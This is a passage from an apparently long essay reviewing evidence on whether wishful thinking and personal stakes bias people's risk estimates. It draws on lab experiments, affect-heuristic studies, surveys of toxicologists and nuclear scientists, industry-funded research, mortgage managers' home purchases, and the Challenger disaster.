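A wish could bias a judgment by lowering the amount of evidence a person demands before accepting the answer they want, or by changing how they interpret each piece of evidence. Psychologists separate these effects with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running score that starts between two boundaries, one for each answer. Each piece of evidence moves the score up or down, with some random noise, and the person answers when it reaches a boundary. In this model, a lower standard of evidence means the score starts closer to the desired boundary, while biased interpretation makes it drift towards that boundary faster than the evidence justifies. The two biases differ in how they affect how often and how quickly people choose the desired answer, so researchers can estimate both from the same set of decisions.

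Strueder and colleagues fitted this model to 147 participants' predictions about coloured squares. They found that people both needed less evidence to predict the colour they wanted and more readily took what they saw as support for it. The second result counts against the biased-guessing account, in which people read the evidence fairly and their wishes affect only the final guess.

Wishes also affect when people stop gathering evidence. In Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot's *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (2019), participants had to judge which of two situations they were in. One was more profitable, but participants could not influence which one they were in. They gathered less evidence before concluding that they were in the profitable situation, and accepted a smaller proportion of supporting evidence. *People's motivations bias how they gather information* (2019), a news report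 on the study, compares this to patients who seek a second opinion mainly when the first diagnosis is grave. Patients may have good reason to do that, since treatment for a grave illness can do harm if the diagnosis is wrong. But an agency that orders a second safety review only when the first is alarming will approve too many dangerous machines, even if every reviewer is honest.

Strueder, Looi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Predictions Under Uncertainty*, compared participants who uncovered the squares of a grid themselves with participants who saw the whole grid at once. Those who searched favoured evidence for the colour they wanted, but their predictions were no more biased than the others'. The longer people searched, the smaller the bias. The follow-up studies suggest that selective stopping may explain part of this pattern. Someone who sees a few welcome squares early on may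 stop and predict what they hoped for, so short searches would go with optimistic predictions even if searching longer changed nobody's mind.

### Does good news count for more than bad?

The best-known claim about optimism and probability comes from a different kind of study. In 2011, Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked people to estimate their own chance of events such as getting cancer, told them how common each event was, and asked them to estimate again. They reported that people tended to lower their estimates readily when the true rate was lower than they had thought, but to raise them only a little when it was higher. If this is right, publishing accident statistics would reassure people more than it alarmed them.

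Shah, Harris, Hahn and others argued in 2016 that people who follow Bayes' rule could produce the same pattern. For example, suppose a woman thinks the average person's risk is 40% and puts her own at 20% because she has a healthy family history. She then learns that the average is only 30%. To keep the same relative advantage in odds, she should lower her own estimate to about 14%. A researcher who compares the 30% with her first answer of 20% will record that she received bad news and ignored it. The researcher will make the opposite mistake with people who think their own risk is above average, but most people think theirs is below average, sometimes correctly, so the errors would not cancel out.

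Engelmann and colleagues add that these studies did not experimentally vary what people had reason to wish for. In a 2021 study of how people revise their estimates of their chances of winning money, Barron found no difference between responses to good and bad news. Results for news about people's own abilities are mixed. The asymmetry may still be real for some kinds of news, but it is too uncertain to explain how people react to warnings about a technology.

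### When a worse harm looks more likely

Some experiments suggest that people lean towards pessimism. In 2009, Harris, Corner and Hahn reported a severity effect, in which worse outcomes seemed more probable. Park and colleagues note that researchers who find such pessimism often explain it by the fact that wrongly expecting safety can do more harm than wrongly expecting trouble.

Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of a failure could be anything from 0 to 20%, with every value equally plausible. If an underestimate and an overestimate of the same size are equally bad, her best single figure is 10%. If each point of underestimate is c times as bad as a point of overestimate, her best figure is the one with a c/(c + 1) chance of exceeding the true value. With c = 3 that is 15%, and with c = 9 it is 18%. She therefore gives a higher figure for a worse failure, even though her knowledge of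 the machine hasn't changed. So the severity effect may partly be a sensible way of reporting uncertainty, which a reader who takes 18% as her central estimate will misunderstand.

The economic models of comforting beliefs predict the opposite of the severity effect. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the loss in the money experiments from 10p to £5, people became more anxious. Their wishful thinking also increased by 2.7 points, but that increase could easily be due to chance. Neither the severity effect nor its opposite showed up clearly at these stakes.

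### From cards to disasters

Wishes strongly affect predictions of whether something will happen, but for disasters this effect matters less than its size suggests. If a plant has a 10% chance of a serious accident in its lifetime, the best prediction is that it won't have one, and its owners and opponents could both say so. People disagree about whether the chance is 10%, 1% or 0.01%, and the experiments found that wishes had small and inconsistent effects on estimates of that kind.

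The effect may be larger for a new technology than for a pack of cards, because the evidence is ambiguous, and ambiguity increased the bias in the shock experiments and the toy-car races. People also can't avoid the bias by counting, as the dot counters did, because the accidents haven't happened yet. A bonus for accuracy or an instruction to think hard might then only make people slower, as it did with the vanishing patterns. Test results or records of near misses would give them something to count.

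When a possible harm is severe, the direction of the error is hard to predict, because a wish for comfort would lower the estimate and caution would raise it. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger when the possible loss is a city rather than £5.

The experiments also did not cover small probabilities. The marked cards never made up less than a tenth of the pack, and the shock experiment used a 50% chance. Lowering an estimate from 50% to 48.6% hardly matters, but the same 1.4-point drop would cut an estimated 2% risk of disaster to 0.6%. If wishes instead reduce every estimate in proportion, the 2% would fall only to about 1.94%.

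## Experiments on whether liking a technology lowers its judged risk

Experiments with card games and electric shocks give people something to hope for, but they involve no real technology. Research on real technologies began with a pattern in surveys. People who rate a technology high in benefit tend to rate it low in risk, and vice versa, which psychologists call the inverse risk-benefit relation. For example, people tend to rate vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays high in benefit and low in risk, and cigarettes, alcohol and food additives low in benefit and high in risk.

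The negative correlation between judged risk and judged benefit is odd because the true correlation should, if anything, be positive. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) points out that useful things may be safe or dangerous, but that society tends to forbid things that are both dangerous and useless. Suppose inventors produce 100 technologies, 25 for each combination of safe or dangerous and useful or useless, and governments ban 20 of the 25 that are dangerous and useless. Of the 30 dangerous technologies still in use, 25 are useful (83%), compared with 25 of the 50 safe ones (50%). The correlation between risk and benefit among the remaining technologies is then +0.33.

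In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) linked this relationship to people's overall evaluation of a technology. People who liked a technology thought it useful and safe, and people who disliked it thought the opposite. Finucane and her colleagues explained this by the affect heuristic, in which people consult their overall feeling about a technology such as nuclear power because this is quicker than working through accident figures.

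The puzzle is less firm than it sounds because Finucane and colleagues hypothesized the positive relation between actual risk and benefit but did not measure it. Their list of technologies included solar power, which is useful and fairly safe, and cigarettes, which are neither. Without those two, the correlation between average risk and benefit ratings weakened from −0.75 to −0.62 among people who rated at their own pace.

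Another possible explanation is that people asked about both risk and benefit balance one rating against the other. To test this, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, asked some Swedish adults only about the risks of 64 activities, others only about the benefits, and a third group about both. The correlation between average risk and benefit ratings was −0.86 when different people gave them and −0.85 when the same people gave both, so the pattern doesn't depend on asking the two questions together.

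### Ratings against the clock

Comparing people who rate the same technology gives better evidence, since real differences between cigarettes and solar power can't affect the result. Finucane and colleagues did this with 54 psychology students in Western Australia, who rated the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities for Australian society. Half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with an on-screen countdown and a beep if they were late, and the rest had no time limit.

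The correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings for each item averaged −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. For alcohol it went from +0.07 to −0.71, and for nuclear power from −0.07 to −0.30. These single-item figures are unreliable because each group had fewer than 30 students, and the difference was statistically significant for only five of the 23 items. But the correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23.

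Finucane and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on feelings when they have little time to think. But the students who were not under time pressure took only about 5.5 seconds per rating, compared with 4.4 seconds for those who were. One extra second leaves little time for analysis, and the beeping may have influenced the ratings by making people tense. The researchers expected time pressure both to limit analysis and to make people tense.

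Either way, the result looks more like a mental shortcut than motivated reasoning, because the association is stronger when people hurry. Four seconds is hardly enough time to build the kind of case that Kunda describes.

### Describing one thing and measuring the other

To test for a causal effect, Finucane and colleagues asked 219 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four sets of texts, which presented the technologies as high in risk, low in risk, high in benefit or low in benefit. Each text discussed only risks or only benefits.

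The text on the safety of nuclear power lowered the technology's average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, though it did not discuss benefits. Most of the other texts had similar side effects, but across all 657 pairs of ratings, the rating that the text did not address moved in the predicted direction in only 34% of cases. It moved the other way in 22% and stayed the same in 44%. Finucane and colleagues emphasise the 45% to 23% split in the half of cases where the text had its intended direct effect, which leaves out everyone the text failed to persuade.

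Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with the same texts and analysed answers from a much larger sample of 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The average changes in the rating that the text did not address were as follows.

| What the text stressed | Other rating | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
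| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

The prediction held for three of the four kinds of text. The exception was text saying that a technology had few benefits, which made people think it less beneficial but not riskier. Two of the three low-benefit texts had also failed to produce the predicted effect in the original experiment. *The role of the affect heuristic and cancer anxiety* (2018) reports the same asymmetry for medical tests. Information about a test's harms lowered its perceived benefits, but information that its benefits were uncertain did not raise its perceived risks.

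Wish-fulfilment bias would make people who see more to gain from a technology see less danger in it, so only the two texts about benefits are relevant to it. The groups that read them each rated risk twice, and the second rating might have shifted a little whatever they read. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any such shift and leaves a difference of 0.48 points on a ten-point scale. The same texts moved benefit ratings about 2.3 points apart. The texts about risk had a much larger effect on the rating they did not address, moving benefit ratings 1.75 points apart. Most of the evidence in this experiment therefore concerns how alarm about a technology lowers its perceived usefulness.

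Efendic and colleagues say that their results fit the affect heuristic but do not show that feeling is the mechanism. Neither they nor Finucane and colleagues showed that the texts changed how people felt about nuclear power and that this feeling then changed the other rating. The replication did ask Americans about their general mood, which is different from their feelings about nuclear power, and found the inverse relation somewhat stronger among people in a pleasant mood.

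### Reasons that need no feeling

A reader can reasonably infer that a useful technology is also fairly safe. The high-benefit text on nuclear power mentioned that it already supplied a substantial share of American electricity. Suppose a reader starts out thinking a technology is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and believes that 90% of safe technologies but only 30% of dangerous ones come into wide use. Once she learns that this one is widely used, the probability that it is safe rises from 50% to

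0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%

She has no stake in the technology and doesn't have to like it. Readers could draw a similar inference in the other direction from the low-risk text, which described federal inspectors at every plant. They might well think that a government would not go to such trouble over something of little use.

People may also give a net rating, treating "how risky is it?" as "how bad is it, all things considered?" Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, found signs of this when they reanalysed an older survey in which 175 people rated technologies, products and activities. The respondents had rated each item's risk of causing death across US society and, separately, estimated how many people it would kill in an average year. Among items with similar estimated deaths and other characteristics, those that gave people more pleasure received lower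 risk ratings, and this association was strongest for technologies. Respondents may have been subtracting some of the enjoyment from their risk ratings.

If this explanation is right, a lower risk rating need not reflect wish-fulfilment bias. A commuter who believes that a self-driving car has a 1% chance of injuring her could lower her risk rating from 6 to 4 after learning how much time it would save, and still believe that the chance is 1%. The wording of the scales may encourage this, because Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", in which case the two scales partly measure the same opinion.

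None of these explanations easily accounts for the failure of the low-benefit texts to raise risk ratings. By these accounts, people should rate a technology as riskier when they like it less, when it looks less established, or when it has fewer benefits to offset its dangers. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of small benefits may be too dull to change people's feelings. They also suggest that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous, which would cancel out part of the effect. Their experiment doesn't show which suggestion is right.

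### Liking a technology and wanting it

Even if feelings lower judged risk, those feelings may not be wishes. A student in Oregon who reads that nuclear power reduces dependence on imported oil may think better of it without wanting a reactor any more than before. Feelings and wishes can also have opposite effects on judged risk. A cancer patient may feel sick at the thought of chemotherapy and still want it badly. If she judges its risks by her feeling, she will overestimate them, whereas wish-fulfilment bias would lead her to underestimate them. The texts in these experiments changed what people knew, and may at the same time have changed what they felt and wanted.

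An experiment could separate these causes by giving everyone the same information and letting chance decide who gains. For example, 900 people might read the same page about a planned reactor, covering its benefits and the test results for its design. The researchers promise 300 of them, chosen by lottery, a year's free electricity if the reactor opens. Another 300 get no promise, but their page has attractive photographs, and the last 300 get only the plain page. The researchers tell everyone that their answers won't influence whether the reactor opens, so nobody has a reason to understate the danger. They then ask each person how probable a specified accident is within twenty years.

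All three groups know equally well how useful the reactor is, so inferences from its usefulness can't make their estimates differ. Participants are also much less likely to rate risk net of benefits if they are asked for the probability of a specified accident instead of how risky the reactor is. If the lottery winners give lower estimates than the people with the plain page, the prospect of gain has affected their judgment. If the photographs lower the estimates just as much, a pleasant impression may be enough to produce the effect, and the researchers would need to check whether the winners just liked the reactor more. The researchers could also use an older technology whose safety record participants don't know, such as a particular model of ferry. They could then pay participants for accuracy and see whose estimates were furthest from the truth.

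Neither Finucane and colleagues nor Efendic and colleagues gave participants a stake of this kind. Their experiments show that describing a technology's benefits can lead people to rate its risk somewhat lower. Wish-fulfilment bias is one of several possible reasons, and the experiments don't favour it over the others.

### Experiments with AI

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports the same inverse relation for AI in surveys of both experts and the public. No experiment seems to have randomly assigned people a stake in AI and then asked them about its dangers. The closest experiments vary what people read.

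Tong and Sopory (2019), in *Does integral affect influence intentions to use artificial intelligence*, gave 273 people messages about an autonomous AI system that screens for skin cancer. The messages described either its risks or its benefits as high, low or uncertain. Compared with people told that the risks were low, those told that the risks were uncertain felt worse about the AI, thought it riskier and saw less benefit in it. This repeats the finding that bad news about risk also lowers perceived benefit, and this time the researchers measured feelings. Feelings and judgments about the AI helped explain how the risk messages affected people's willingness to use it, but not how the benefit messages did. As with nuclear power, the evidence is weaker for messages about benefits, which are the ones that matter for wish-fulfilment bias.

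Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They divided 10,800 people in the United States and Britain into groups that read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, or read no headlines. In the last of the three experiments, 4,800 participants rated how likely various harms were within ten years and, separately, how serious each would be. Separating the two avoids much of the ambiguity of a single question about risk, although participants rated likelihood on a scale from 1 to 10, not as a probability.

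Hoes and Gilardi studied whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms, so the regressions they report concern the headlines about catastrophe. Other researchers could use their published data to check whether headlines about AI's benefits made a catastrophe seem less likely. But participants who read about the benefits stood to gain no more from AI than the others did, so lower ratings of its likelihood could come from what they had learned rather than what they wanted.

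## Do experts with a stake in a technology see less risk in it?

Unlike the participants in these experiments, many experts have something to gain from the technology they judge. A toxicologist at a chemical company needs the company's products to sell, while one at a university usually doesn't, and researchers have compared their answers to the same questions. Others have compared studies by who funded them, or examined how people in an industry used their own money. These comparisons involve real stakes and real expertise, but researchers didn't assign the jobs or grants at random, so something other than the stakes could explain any differences.

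### Toxicologists and their employers

Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, asked American toxicologists whether they agreed that, if there is evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues put the same statement to 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993 (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and to 312 British ones in 1994 (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). The shares who agreed were as follows.

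| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Industry toxicologists agreed least often in every country, but the gap between them and university toxicologists was smaller in Canada (16 points) and Britain (10) than in the United States (27). The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so chance alone could produce a 16-point gap.

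Their answers to a more general statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, are more suggestive. In Britain, 52% of industry toxicologists agreed with this, but only 30% agreed with the statement about cancer. Among university toxicologists the figures were 37% and 39%. In Canada, agreement with the cancer statement was 26 points lower than with the general one in industry, and 13 points lower in universities. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic report the same reversal in a shorter account of the American survey, which covered 170 toxicologists. Those in industry trusted animal tests somewhat more than their colleagues did in general, but less when a test found cancer. This looks more like the motivated reasoning that Kunda described than like a general distrust of animal tests, which would apply whatever the tests found.

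Industry toxicologists may also see less risk because testing products for a living makes them think more about the limits of animal tests. Cancer tests give animals very large doses, and 86% of the British toxicologists, most of whom did not work in industry, agreed that such tests overestimate human risk because some effects occur only at high doses. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving industry toxicologists the same animal study and telling half of them that their own employer makes the chemical, and the other half that a competitor does. The objection to high doses applies equally in both cases, so if the toxicologists trusted the study less when the chemical was their employer's, even in anonymous answers, wishful thinking would be the likelier cause.

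Wishful thinking should also be strongest for hazards in which a person has a stake, but the British results on this are mixed. For six of 29 hazards, university toxicologists were at least 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to call the risk moderate or high. A commercial stake could explain the gap for prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs and chemical pollution at work, but not for alcohol, suntanning and nuclear reactors, which few toxicologists in the drug and chemical industries depend on. Pesticides in food, where a commercial stake would also predict a gap, are not among the six, though university toxicologists rated their risk much higher than government toxicologists did. At least part of the gap between university and industry toxicologists therefore seems to come from a general difference in outlook.

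Slovic and colleagues warn that the groups also differed in other ways. Women made up 38% of the university toxicologists but 23% of those in industry, and women gave higher ratings for 27 of the 29 hazards. But this can't explain much of the gap between the groups. If women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard at least moderate, their larger share of the university group would produce a gap of only 3 points. Experience is harder to rule out, since industry toxicologists had done more testing and evaluation. But when the British toxicologists read results for an unnamed chemical, those with more years of experimental work were slightly more likely to see strong evidence of cancer, so experience doesn't always reassure people.

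### When industry scientists say they don't know

A more recent survey found larger gaps. *Perceptions about the use of behavioral (eco)toxicology to protect human health* (Ford, Ågerstrand and colleagues, 2023) asked 166 scientists about pollutants that alter behaviour. Similar shares of academics (84%) and industry scientists (78%) agreed that contaminants *can* affect human behaviour, but 71% of academics and only 44% of industry scientists agreed that contaminants *are* affecting it. While 80% of academics agreed that regulators should take effects on behaviour into account, only 30% of industry scientists did. Government scientists mostly agreed with the academics.

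The industry scientists expressed doubt more than denial. None of the 46 disagreed that contaminants are affecting human behaviour, but 57% were neutral or said they didn't know, compared with 28% of academics. They were also the most likely to disagree that scientists understand the risks. This resembles the laboratory finding that people demand more evidence before accepting an answer they don't want, but the academics may equally be demanding too little evidence.

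A financial stake could lead scientists to give the same answers without changing what they believe. Regulators usually base the limit for a chemical on the most sensitive test available, so accepting behavioural tests could lead to tighter limits or a ban. A company scientist who sees this has a reason to call the tests unreliable, even if she thinks they are reliable. In the University of Portsmouth's *New research exposes divide between industry scientists and academic scientists* (2025), Ford says that industry seems to fear higher costs and unwelcome discoveries. This is Ford's interpretation of the answers, and the survey had no question about motives.

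The academics also had a stake. Two thirds of them had worked with behavioural tests, compared with 40% of the industry scientists. Of the people who had worked with these tests, 76% called the experiments reliable, compared with 42% of those who had not. If experience with the tests were the only difference between the groups, about 65% of academics and 56% of industry scientists would have called the experiments reliable. The actual figures were 76% and 30%, so attachment to their own methods might account for about a fifth of the gap.

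Many toxicologists think that both industry and environmental groups misstate chemical risks. In STATS's *Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009), a survey of 937 toxicologists, 57% of those with an opinion thought that the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, understated the risks, and 96% thought that the environmental group Greenpeace overstated them.

### Nuclear waste and nanotechnology

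Experts' views of risk also vary by employer in the nuclear field, where the disagreement is older and more political. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those in universities and in state or local government tended to see more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. This difference held across fields, though life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers. Federal employees may have been among the less worried because their employer had a stake, since the federal government ran the nuclear weapons programme and was responsible for its waste.

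Knowledge could also explain why experts see less risk. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, compares what appears to be the same group of scientists, all from Colorado and New Mexico, with four other groups from those states. A quarter of the scientists thought that permanent storage of nuclear waste posed "extreme" or "a lot of" risk, compared with 35% of business association members, 56% of the public and 69% of members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. People who knew more about radiation saw less risk in every group, even the Sierra Club, whose members had little reason to want nuclear waste to be safe. This doesn't prove that the lower estimates were right, because someone can know a lot about radiation but little about how storage sites fail.

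Selection is also hard to rule out. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, studied scientists at federal nuclear laboratories and members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an organisation critical of the nuclear industry. People who already disagreed about radiation would tend to join different groups. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that worry about nuclear power partly stood in for wider criticism of American society. If so, political views could affect both a scientist's choice of employer and estimate of the risk.

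Barke and colleagues distinguish what scientists believe about the relationship between low doses of radiation and cancer from what they think safety rules should assume about it. This distinction is useful in any survey of experts, because a scientist may believe that very low doses are harmless and still want the rules to treat them as dangerous, in case she is wrong. Researchers who asked her only about the rules would mistake her caution for a belief that low doses are dangerous.

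Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the atomic and molecular scale, is the best-known case of scientists worrying more than the public about some risks of their own field. For *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007), Scheufele, Corley and colleagues surveyed 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers and 1,015 other adults. The researchers were more optimistic about the benefits and less worried about five of seven risks, including lost jobs, lost privacy and self-replicating robots, but more worried about pollution and new health problems. According to Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007), a blog post on the survey, over 30% of the scientists and 20% of the public were concerned about health.

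These scientists had built careers on nanotechnology, so a stake does not always make experts less worried than outsiders. But they also knew more than the public did, and scientists with the same knowledge and no career in the field might have worried even more. Scheufele explained in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* that the scientists were reporting a lack of research, not problems. Most of the public had never heard about that gap. A better test would compare nanotechnology researchers with toxicologists who had read the same studies but had nothing to gain from the field's success.

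The pattern isn't universal even for nanotechnology. *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007), a smaller Swiss study, compared 375 members of the public with 46 experts and found that the public was more concerned.

### Who paid for the study

Sandia National Laboratories, part of the US nuclear weapons programme, paid for the survey in Colorado and New Mexico. Some readers will trust the survey's findings less for that reason. Most of the evidence on whether they should do so comes from medicine.

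*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that had compared studies of drugs and medical devices by sponsor. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The evidence on harms, which matters most for risk, was much weaker. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harms, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true effect could lie in either direction.

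Findings on bisphenol A, a chemical used to make hard plastics, split more starkly by funding source. In 2005, vom Saal and Hughes reviewed 115 animal studies of low doses. Of the 104 government-funded studies, 94 reported significant effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. Vom Saal also had a stake in the answer, because he had published some of the early findings of low-dose effects. A significant effect in a rat does not necessarily mean harm to people, and university laboratories may leave studies that find nothing unpublished. Still, the difference between 90% and zero is too large to be due to chance.

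A sponsor can influence a study's result through its choice of question, even if nobody engages in wishful thinking. University researchers, for example, carry out most studies of how chemicals affect behaviour, and a company that tests only for death, growth and reproduction won't find an effect on behaviour. The sponsor can also influence the result by choosing how many people to study. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that no one in a trial of 300 people taking it will have that reaction.

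The choice of comparison or test animal can also make a product look safer. A new drug will seem to have milder side effects if a trial compares it with a high dose of an older one. Vom Saal and Hughes complained that many of the reassuring studies of bisphenol A used a strain of rat that responds poorly to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A imitates.

Selective publication can bias the record even if every study is sound. Suppose a company runs ten studies of a real danger, and five detect it. If the company publishes the five that missed it and only one of the others, readers will see evidence of danger in one study out of six. This can happen without wishful thinking, since the scientists can report each experiment honestly and the manager who chooses which ones to publish may know exactly how dangerous the product is.

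Wishful belief could enter more easily when researchers interpret their results. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. This may be a sign of wishful belief, but a marketing department could write a favourable conclusion without believing it. A stronger test would give scientists identical results and assign the sponsor at random. If those with a stake in the product still judged it safer than others did when answering anonymously, and when paid to predict the outcome of a later trial, deliberate misrepresentation would be a poor explanation.

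Experts disagree about how much weight to give a study's funding source. When the Center for Media and Public Affairs (2013) surveyed experts on risk assessment, 82% wanted the same quality criteria for all studies, whoever had produced them. UCSF PRHE (2025), a programme on reproductive health and the environment at the University of California, San Francisco, told the US Environmental Protection Agency to treat industry sponsorship as a risk of bias in itself. Lundh and colleagues' review gives some support to the second view. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard quality criteria, and better on blinding, so those criteria would not have explained why their results were more favourable. But marking down every sponsored study would penalise good ones, and it would not address the loyalties of academics.

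### Houses bought near the peak

People can say things they don't believe in surveys and published studies, but what they do with their own money is harder to fake. A banker who sells mortgage investments could praise the housing market to customers while privately expecting prices to fall by 30%, but he would then expect to lose $300,000 by buying a $1 million holiday home. If he buys one, he probably believes what he tells his customers.

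In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), the housing study Bénabou cites, Cheng, Raina and Xiong applied this test to the people who packaged American mortgages into investments before the 2008 financial crisis. They took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of an industry conference and traced their home purchases and sales through property records. For comparison, they also traced the transactions of 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property and 400 financial analysts who did not cover housebuilders.

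Between 2004 and 2006, the managers were more likely than the comparison groups to buy a second home or move to a more expensive one, and their property investments did worse. If they had known about the bubble, they should have sold their homes before prices fell, or at least avoided buying more property, but on average they did neither. This is strong evidence against the theory that most of them saw the crash coming and lied about it.

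It also counts against the idea that they were calm because they were better informed, since better information should have saved them money. But they may have been misinformed. House prices across the United States had not fallen sharply in decades, and someone who worked every day with models built on that record could have trusted it too much without any wishful thinking. Selection also remains a possible explanation, as does rising pay, because people with large bonuses buy larger houses whatever they expect prices to do. Comparing them with the financial analysts, who also earned bonuses, partly controls for pay.

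Wishful thinking would be a more likely explanation if confidence rose with the size of the stake. For example, two managers might join the same bank in the same year, with similar views on housing and access to the same data, but one's bonus depends on mortgage sales and the other's on corporate loans. If the first starts buying property and the second doesn't, even though they earn the same amount, neither selection nor information explains the difference very well. The evidence would be stronger if the bank had assigned them to their departments at random.

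Researchers could do something similar for technological risks by checking whether reactor engineers buy homes near their plants, or whether chemists use their employer's pesticides in their own gardens. Slovic and colleagues came close to this by asking Canadian toxicologists whether they tried hard to avoid chemicals in daily life. 32% said they did, while 83% thought that chemicals had improved people's health more than they had harmed it, so at least 15% must have given both answers. The two answers are compatible, since someone can approve of chemicals in general and still avoid them at home. But researchers who asked only for the general opinion would have missed this personal caution.

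This test works only for dangers that people can avoid on their own. An engineer who fears an accident at one plant can live fifty miles away. If he fears a disaster that would reach everyone, moving won't protect him, so we can't infer what he believes from where he lives. He could quit his job, but that would be a large sacrifice and would do little to reduce the danger if the company hired someone else. People who stay in such jobs may therefore be worried, and their staying is much weaker evidence of confidence than buying a house at the top of the market.

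## Risk estimates made before accidents, and warnings that proved too strong

Surveys of experts can show that people with a stake in a technology see less danger in it, but they seldom show who is right. An accident can partly answer that question if someone had already recorded a risk estimate. Investigators can compare the estimate with the evidence its author had at the time and ask why the author chose it. Possible reasons include wish-fulfilment bias, lack of time, poor information and dishonesty, and inquiries often find signs of several of these at once.

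### The space shuttle Challenger

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that estimates of the chance of such a loss ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by NASA's managers. If the managers' figure was right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

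The managers stood to gain from a low figure because NASA relied on government money and had promised the government frequent flights. They also had evidence against such a figure. The range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, about 4%. Feynman thought 2% more reasonable for a mature design, and guessed that great care might bring it below 1%, but probably not to 0.1%. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no people, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

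The shuttle's 24 earlier successes were weak evidence of safety, because even with a 1 in 100 chance of losing a shuttle on each flight, NASA had a 79% chance of getting through 24 flights without a loss. The state of the O-rings after those flights was more informative. The rings were not designed to erode, but hot gas had eaten into them on several flights. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was meant to carry. Nobody understood why the erosion varied so much between flights, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

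He found similar reasoning about the main engines. Under the original rule, NASA could certify engines for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice that long without failure. Cracks then appeared in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit for the blades at 1,375 seconds instead of half that. Officials could answer objections by pointing to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, but two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. A lower limit would have been awkward because Challenger was due to fly with an engine very close to the existing limit.

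Choosing the one good turbine looks like the case-building Kunda described, but people under pressure to launch on time might make the same choice while knowing it was a poor one. Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure and did not decide between them. The managers may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep funding them, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they hardly talked to their engineers.

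Comparisons within the shuttle programme offer a little evidence about wish-fulfilment bias. For the main engines alone, an independent consultant put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000. The consultant had the least to lose and gave the highest figure, as we would expect if the bias affected the estimates. But the Marshall engineers' jobs also depended on the shuttle, and their figure was more than 300 times that of the managers they reported to. Feynman also found no decline in standards among the people who wrote the shuttle's flight software, who presumably wanted it to fly as much as anyone. A separate group looked for faults in their work, and they took every late error seriously.

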